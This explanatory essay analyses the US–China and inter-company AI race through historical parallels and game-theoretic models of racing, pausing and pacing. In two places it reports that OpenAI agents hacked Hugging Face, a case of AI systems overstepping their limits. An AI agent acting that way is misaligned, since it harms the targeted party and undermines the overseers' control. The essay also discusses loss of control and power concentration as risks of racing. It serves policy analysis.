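- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
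- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models said it would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the government proposals for its AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited the rivalry in support of every one of them, including looser copyright rules for training data.

These examples show that companies found the story useful, but that doesn't make it false. Transformer acknowledges that some people who spread it sincerely believed it. Some also wanted stricter policies that their own industry disliked. For example, Amodei called for tighter chip controls, which Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed. So commercial interest explains the lobbying against regulation better than it explains the belief in a race.

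Competition would also exist without the arms race story. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American alarm grew largely in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now. American companies would still compete with one another for customers and investors if China had no AI industry. The story could make this competition faster and less careful, or make agreements harder to reach, but its effect is difficult to measure because Chinese developers have also had to respond to real American chip controls and progress.

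### Two misjudged rivals

The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons programme before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than a year earlier and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

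The German army concluded in early 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The Manhattan Project began in earnest later that year and cost about $2 billion, while Germany spent roughly $2 million on its nuclear work during the war. The Americans did not learn how far behind the Germans were until November 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of that year, once he knew that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first American test, and in August the United States used the bomb against Japan.

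This case shows that a country can race for years against a rival that has dropped out, and that the work may continue after the original reason for it is gone. It doesn't show that starting was a mistake, because so little was known in 1939 and wrongly ignoring a German bomb could have been far worse than building an unnecessary American one. The project also helped a different rival, because spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

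The second misjudgement was the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted about mass-producing such missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

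By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The actual number was probably four, while the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles as well as others on submarines. Despite this lead, the Kennedy administration expanded its force to about 1,000 intercontinental missiles over the next few years. The Soviet Union then built rapidly and had more of them than the United States by about 1970.

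The missile gap is the closer parallel to the account of AI companies lobbying in Washington, because some of the people who spread fear of the gap stood to gain from it. But Khrushchev spread that fear too, which is a reason not to take a Chinese laboratory's boasts or modesty at face value. The rivalry was also real, since the Americans were badly wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had but right that it wanted them.

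Outsiders now know more about Chinese AI than Americans knew about Soviet missiles in 1958, since anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. They know much less about unreleased models and about what Chinese leaders intend. Wrong beliefs about a Chinese AGI project, including the belief that none exists, could therefore last for a long time, as American beliefs about the German bomb did.

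### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is a bad idea even if the racers' premises are true. They assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers, which they call successive barriers to winning.

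One risk of racing is war. If American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need huge data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare time for safety work. If China can steal American models, racing won't give the United States a lasting lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

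Another danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in a system's capability, which would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of.

Winning could also concentrate power at home. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely and might end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

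They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and they illustrate this with made-up payoffs. In each cell the first number is for the United States and the second is for China:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table, read in the usual way, has the 2 and the 0 reversed, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The version here follows their explanation that each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman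 think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

That result depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back while the other side races. In the table, this outcome is worth 0, only slightly worse than the 1 each side gets when both race. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome were worth −50 and nothing else changed, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 86% confident that China would too, which would make verification far more important.

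Some of the dangers may also be smaller than opponents of racing suggest. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing but doubt that a preventive war is likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that governments will sometimes risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. Threats to sabotage a rival's project might restrain a race without open war, though they carry their own risks.

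The danger of concentrated power deters racing less than it might seem to, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power. A president or chief executive might welcome an outcome that citizens fear. Supporters of racing can also accept that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous and still prefer it to a Chinese one.

The argument has little force against people who want to lead in AI for ordinary economic or military reasons, since they need not believe in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman recognize that most American policy in 2024 was of this kind and don't object to it. Their argument also doesn't imply that a country should stop alone. In a stag hunt, racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so a government could accept that it is in a trap and keep racing because it doesn't trust the other side to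 stop.

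## When rushing pays: games played once

Katzke and Futerman chose payoffs that produce a stag hunt, and other payoffs would have produced a different game. A more informative approach is to first set values for winning, losing, halting and disaster, and then add the risk of disaster. The resulting game depends largely on the risk if one side races alone and the risk if both race.

### One table, four games

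Suppose two developers, either companies or countries, each decide once whether to race or halt, without knowing what the other will do. If both halt, each gets 60. If one races alone and avoids disaster, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning 100 or losing and getting 20, which averages 60. A disaster leaves both with 0 whoever caused it, so the danger is a shared hazard, meaning that one developer's speed puts everyone at risk.

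Let p1 be the probability of disaster if only one races, and p2 the probability if both do. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's:

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 60, 60 | 20(1 − p1), 100(1 − p1) |
| A races | 100(1 − p1), 20(1 − p1) | 60(1 − p2), 60(1 − p2) |

If B halts, A gets 60 by halting and 100(1 − p1) by racing, so racing is better when p1 is below 40%. If B races, A gets 20(1 − p1) by halting and 60(1 − p2) by racing. Halting is then better only when p2 is above (2 + p1)/3, which is 70% if p1 is 10% and about 83% if p1 is 50%. Four pairs of risks give four different games, shown here with A's payoffs:

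| p1 | p2 | Both halt | A races alone | A halts alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 60 | 90 | 18 | 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 24 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 90% | 60 | 90 | 18 | 6 | Chicken |
| 50% | 90% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Halting is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does (90 instead of 60 if B halts, 48 instead of 18 if B races). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 48, although each would have got 60 if both had halted. A promise to halt does little to change this unless somebody can enforce it.

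In the stag hunt, A would rather halt if B halts, because racing would bring only 50. But if B races, A does better by racing too, which brings 24 instead of 10. A should therefore halt if it is more than 58% confident that B will. The two don't need anyone to enforce an agreement to halt, but each needs good evidence that the other is keeping it.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the AI version, having one developer race is fairly safe, but disaster is almost certain if both do. Each developer wants to be the only racer, but would rather halt than race if the other is certain to. The game therefore has two equilibria, each with one developer racing and the other halting. A developer gains by being the first to convince the other that it will never stop, but if both commit to racing, they almost guarantee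 a disaster.

When the risks are 50% and 90%, halting is better whatever the rival does. A developer that believed these numbers would stop without any treaty. It would still be in serious danger if its rival carried on, since halting alone is worth only 10.

### Which game is it?

Nobody can measure p1 directly. The most useful evidence would show whether methods for controlling AI keep working as models become more capable, and how much safety a developer gains by taking more time. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which shows that control can already fail, but the incident is little guide to how often a failure in a far stronger system would be catastrophic.

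The other risk, p2, depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If two projects each carry an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 19%, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma in the table. If each carries a 50% risk, the chance is 75%, and the game is a stag hunt. With independent risks the game is never chicken, and halting becomes dominant only when each project's own risk is above two-thirds. To raise the danger from 10% to 90%, the rivalry would have to make both projects much more reckless. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have begun to test whether developers drop safety work under pressure.

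The payoffs also matter. If AI has no finish line, coming first might be worth 70 rather than 100, and halting would then be the best reply to a halt once the risk exceeded about 14%. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and end poverty may put a low value on halting. If both sides valued a mutual halt at only 40, they would prefer to race together when the risks are 10% and 20%, because racing together is worth 48, and there would be no dilemma.

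A lead also changes the payoffs. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if both raced. If p2 is 20%, A could expect 67 from a race and B only 29, compared with 60 each from a mutual halt, so B would want an agreement to halt and A would refuse it.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, conclude that the United States should become more interested in a truce as China catches up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They accept that each step ahead in AI might be worth more than the last, as it would be if AI sped up its own development. This gives a clear leader more reason to race, but they think two evenly matched competitors would gain little because each could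 match the other's investment. Their argument depends on a truce being available, because without one the two runners who start level should still run.

### When the players disagree about the risk

The table assumes that both developers believe the same numbers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, makes the same assumption. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects safety. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. In reality, the two sides may judge those downsides very differently.

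Suppose A believes the risks are 10% and 20%, while B believes they are 50% and 60%. A races whatever B does. B would prefer that both halt, but it expects A to race, so it races too, because by its own estimate it gets 24 from racing and only 10 from halting. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race. If B thought the risks were 50% and 90%, it would halt and leave A to race alone.

Even two pessimists can end up racing. If both believe the risks are 50% and 60%, each still races when it thinks the other is more than 42% likely to be an optimist. A government that fears AI therefore has to convince its rival that its fear is real, and private warnings from its own scientists won't do that. Evidence that both governments trust, such as results from joint tests, would be more useful than equally good evidence that only one has seen.

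### Is AI really an arms race?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in Time in 2023 that AI may not be an arms race. In a classic arms race, each side can hope to win by building more weapons. With AI, she wrote, the winner may be the AI, so rushing could be the losing move even for a selfish player. She listed several factors that determine which game the players are in, including how much safety they gain by going slower, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when others speed up. These factors correspond closely to the entries in the payoff table.

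Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that a sprint might break the ice, but he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to start running.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that AI companies can race even when their incentives don't favour it, in response to the common objection that they plainly are racing and their leaders admit it. For example, several cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, even though the horses could be full of enemy soldiers. The difference between behaviour and incentives matters because people use the supposed incentives to justify imposing risks on everyone else and giving up on an agreement.

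The table supports Grace's main point, since the same prizes produce a prisoner's dilemma at low risks and a reason to halt alone at high ones. It also shows the limits of her argument, because in a stag hunt someone who accepts all her premises may still race out of distrust of the rival. Halting is the better choice whatever the rival does only in the most dangerous of the four games. Grace's earlier essay for AI Impacts illustrated that situation with eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because they know it would do them no good. She acknowledged there that developers might be badly wrong about the danger of AI, in which case their interests would not protect them.

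### The selfish moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would serve a state's own interests. In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives its system a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while pausing makes its system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each state, where C can be much larger than 1.

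Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state then races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6, and pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between these values the game is a stag hunt. A less valuable prize makes a pause easier. For example, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, a mutual pause can hold once C is above about 0.8.

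A large lead produces a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The rival then races to overtake it. Opponents of a unilateral pause warn about this outcome, but here the leader pauses out of self-interest.

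*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI that is based on the model, concludes that a state could support a moratorium out of self-interest alone. A missile mainly threatens the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer too. The model shows only that this is possible, not that states are in that position now, and the essay concedes that current investment suggests they still think racing is worth the danger.

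The model's assumptions also favor moratoriums. In it, a pause removes all the risk and still ends with somebody building superintelligence, so neither state gives up the benefits. The 15% figure is weakly supported as well. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to turn out extremely badly. Those estimates don't measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing.

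They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023, including opinion polls and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which his successor revoked in January 2025. The calls for pacing in 2026 are stronger evidence of concern inside the industry. But the perceived prize may be rising too, since the advances that make AI look dangerous also make it look valuable, and the model's outcome depends on the ratio between the two.

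### Do leaders weigh the risk this way?

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a rule for when racing against a rival that has halted is too risky. Racing stops being worthwhile when the risk of disaster exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster, with both measured against a mutual halt. In the payoff table, the gain is 40 and the loss is 60, so the limit is 40%. If the loss were nine times the gain, the limit would be 10%, and if it were 99 times the gain, 1%.

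The table's payoffs favor racing because they make the end of civilization only one and a half times as bad as winning is good. At Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, racing against a halted rival would be worthwhile under those payoffs, but not if he thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

Leaders may value the outcomes differently from the table. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Taken literally, this makes defeat as bad as disaster, which would change the loser's payoff in the table from 20 to 0. Racing would then be the best reply to racing at any risk below 100%, so the game couldn't be chicken and halting couldn't be a dominant strategy.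 But the 40% limit against a rival that halts would stay the same, because a developer that halts alongside its rival doesn't lose to it. Fear of defeat therefore makes an agreement harder to trust but no less desirable, and Bessent's argument depends mostly on his claim that China won't pause.

The selfish moratorium also depends on the payoffs of whoever makes the decision, and a leader's private payoffs may differ from the country's. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which might tempt an ageing leader to gamble. Grace had made a related point, that researchers and investors care much more than the public about which company wins. If victory were worth 200 to the person who decides, with nothing else in the table changed, that person would race against a halted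 rival at any risk below 70%.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers that refuse to halt can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up to win. Much of the later mathematical work on AI races builds on this model.

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

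A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution rarely changes who wins, because it adds only one point to a team's score. If µ is close to 0, the team that takes the greatest risk wins, so all teams abandon safety.

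Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

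Under this formula, more teams make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

Information can also increase the danger. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
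| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. For example, the leader might be 0.3 points ahead with enmity at 1, meaning that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would accept the resulting 80% risk of disaster. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

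Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With a µ of 2 and five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

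Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it leaves out halting. Its more useful results show which factors raise or lower the risk, though later researchers found that one of these results depends on an unrealistic assumption.

### Luck and the number of competitors

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the assumption that the highest score always wins with a model that includes luck. Two states compete, and "decisiveness" determines how reliably the better score wins. When decisiveness is low, the weaker state often wins by chance, so cutting corners gains little and both states are more careful.

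Luck changes the result about information. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of 6, where a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, public information is safer. It would still be safest if states didn't know even their own strength, but that is hardly realistic for AI companies that test their own models.

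The paper illustrates the two effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik when the United States was four months from launching its own satellite, and the Americans sped up. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals did not build their own in response. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because other explanations fit them too.

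Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state controls a smaller part of the total risk, so it has less reason to prioritize safety. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, this can halve the safety each state chooses. The relaxed assumption fits AI better than the original, since a company in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

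Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies rather than states. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of money and computing power is spread over more companies, a larger share of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

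Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why companies ask for regulation while they race. A rule that binds all of them removes some of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so they can want it for selfish reasons.

In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few companies, it can also reduce the danger because they spend more on safety, but above the critical number of companies it increases the danger. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few developers. A company that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down, which is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, where a rival races regardless.

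*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies either to rush a product's release or to delay it so that they can learn from their rivals' mistakes. An advantage to releasing first makes a rush more likely, and so does technology that the companies have in common.

### The suicide region

The bleakest of these models is by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. It describes two players that are each able to deploy AGI and must decide whether to do it now. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of building it, and D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

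- The player that deploys gets πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The player that waits gets −(1 − π)D, because its rival deploys and a catastrophe would harm both.

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe.

For example, let V be 100, π 80%, I 10 and D 1,000. Deploying is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and waiting is worth −200. The player deploys, even though both players would get 0 if neither did. Doubling D lowers the payoffs to −330 and −400, but the difference between them is still 70. Tan calls the range of values where players rush into an expected loss the suicide region. In this example it runs from a V of 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as D grows.

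In Tan's model, a player that holds back gains no safety. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason only against attacking.

The key assumption is that if the player waits, the rival will deploy an AI that is just as dangerous. In the payoff table, this means ignoring the column in which B halts and setting p1 equal to p2. Racing is then always the better choice. The size of the catastrophe matters again if there is some chance that the rival will wait too. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice when that chance is above 35%. If the catastrophe is twice as large, the threshold falls to 17.5%, so a larger catastrophe now strengthens the case for waiting.

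Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before it starts. Tan may be right about the last weeks before two rivals deploy, but the argument is less convincing for the years before, when developers make many decisions and can respond to each other, as they do in models with adjustable speeds such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

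The catastrophe also stops cancelling out of the comparison between deploying and waiting if each player thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a player believes that its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Waiting is now worth −300, so the advantage of deploying rises from 70 to 170, and it increases further as the catastrophe gets worse. The people most afraid of AI then have the strongest reason to build it first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified competing by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals, which can't be true of all three.

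Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could require a developer to deposit money before deploying, and keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits nobody could afford. Or the winner could promise part of the prize to the loser. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49% to do the same. A share of 25% would only raise the value at which players rush from 12.5 to 25, still far below the value at which deploying would be worth the risk.

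## When slowing down together can last: games played over time

AI developers release models every few months, study what their rivals release and change their plans in response. A company that speeds up today may therefore face a faster rival next year, which gives it a reason for restraint that it wouldn't have if the developers chose only once and couldn't respond to each other.

Suppose each of the two bakery owners deciding whether to open on Sundays values a Sunday at 4 if only their own shop opens, 3 if both stay closed, 2 if both open, and 1 if only the rival opens. If there were only one Sunday, both would open. When the choice returns every week, each owner can follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: stay closed as long as the other does, and after the first breach, open every Sunday. An owner who breaks this truce gains 1 on the first Sunday and loses 1 on every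 Sunday after it. Breaking it is worthwhile only for an owner so impatient that next week matters less than half as much as this week.

The rule works only if each owner soon notices what the other does. Suppose an owner values each week at 90% of the week before. If the rival would take seven weeks to notice a breach, the owner gains more on those seven Sundays than he or she loses on all the later ones, so the truce collapses.

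The rule also works only if developers can retaliate later. A developer that could gain a decisive advantage by speeding up once would have no retaliation to fear. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months might be decisive therefore has little reason to expect repeated play to sustain a slowdown.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, turns pacing into a game of this kind. It has two players, which the paper treats as companies, although the results might also apply to the United States and China. The game works as follows:

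1. At every moment each company chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, its top speed. It can change speed whenever it likes, and its capability is the total of its progress so far.
2. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, which lies between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the capability that safety researchers and institutions are ready for. If *g* is 1/2, safety work advances half as fast as a company at top speed.
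3. While the more capable company stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The rate at which disasters occur is the hazard, which may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't remove the hazard until the threshold has caught up.
4. A company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In symbols, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns e^(αA − βB). A disaster ends both companies' profits permanently.

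Here, a company that paces moves at speed *g*, which keeps its capability level with the threshold, while one that races moves at speed 1 and gets further and further ahead of safety.

The hazard may therefore change during a race, which makes it hard to compare with other quantities. The paper replaces it with a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the companies as the changing hazard does.

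### What slowing down costs

A company that slows from 1 to *g* gives up 1 − *g* of its speed, which lowers the growth of its profits by (1 − *g*)α. If its rival slows down too, the company gets (1 − *g*)β of that back, because the rival's progress no longer eats into its profits as quickly. So a shared slowdown costs each company (1 − *g*)(α − β), and a lonely one costs (1 − *g*)α. In return, a company that keeps the frontier at the threshold avoids the hazard. The two costs are the cutoffs between three regions:

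| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2. The lower cutoff is then 1/2 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, and the upper cutoff is 1/2 × 2, or 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the two, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the companies start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each of them and racing about 0.345, measured against their current profits. Both would be 16% better off pacing, but they may still end up racing because racing is also an equilibrium.

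This is a stag hunt played over time, and some company leaders describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

The cutoffs rise with profit growth, so pacing can last in a fast-growing industry only if racing is very dangerous. Suppose a race doubled both companies' profits every year and safety work advanced at half their top speed. Pacing could then last only if racing carried at least a roughly 29% chance of disaster each year. This probably overstates the difficulty, since the model lets profits grow forever and assumes companies care about nothing else. If they also counted the harm to everyone outside the industry, they would pace at lower hazards.

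Faster safety research also changes the game, because companies give up less by pacing themselves. In the same example, with a hazard of 0.9 at every point above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. If *g* drops to 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and racing is the only equilibrium. Companies are least willing to wait for safety research when it is slowest, which is when a cautious person would most want them to wait. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, a permanent race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

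### Why a rival may not follow

Suppose that in the same example one company is slightly ahead. Its capability is 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of safety, and the rival keeps going at top speed until it catches up.

The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth about 0.37 to the leader by the paper's formulas. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and slowing down is worth only 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along.

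So between the two cutoffs, a company can't bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. A rival that expects the race to resume has no reason to join, and its racing then confirms the first company's fears. To move from racing to pacing, the companies have to change their expectations at about the same time. A public start date and a way for each company to check that the other has kept to it might bring this about.

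The companies can then use a grim trigger like the bakers'. They pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this sustains permanent pacing from a level start whenever both prefer it to a race. A company that carries out the threat also endangers itself, but the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no threat can produce lasting pacing, because either company would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

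Even successful pacing is demanding for the leader, which has to hold back while its rival catches up. Pacing also can't begin if capability is already far above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would then mean giving up too much growth and leaving the companies exposed to disaster in the meantime, so the leader keeps racing. Companies that put off pacing for too long may therefore lose the option.

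A leader could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Nobody has to enforce it, because the follower can threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks the pact, and the shared discoveries keep that threat credible. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a follower far behind can't threaten much, while one that is nearly level has a good chance of winning and little reason to accept.

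### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far has assumed that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, companies use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this by assuming that each new model stays hidden from rivals for a fixed time before its release. A company that stops pacing can then race at full speed for that entire time before anyone reacts, and it keeps its lead when its rival starts racing too.

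The effect of this delay depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff, it can last with any delay. Between the two, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is 0.09. These units can't be converted to months, but companies that see a hazard of 0.6 rather than 0.9 need to learn about each other's progress about seven times as quickly.

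In the model, hidden AI systems can't cause a disaster until they are released. This assumption is optimistic, since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that AI systems can do harm before release. Companies could shorten the delay by letting outsiders follow their internal work. The paper mentions METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an example of an evaluator that could follow this work from inside a company.

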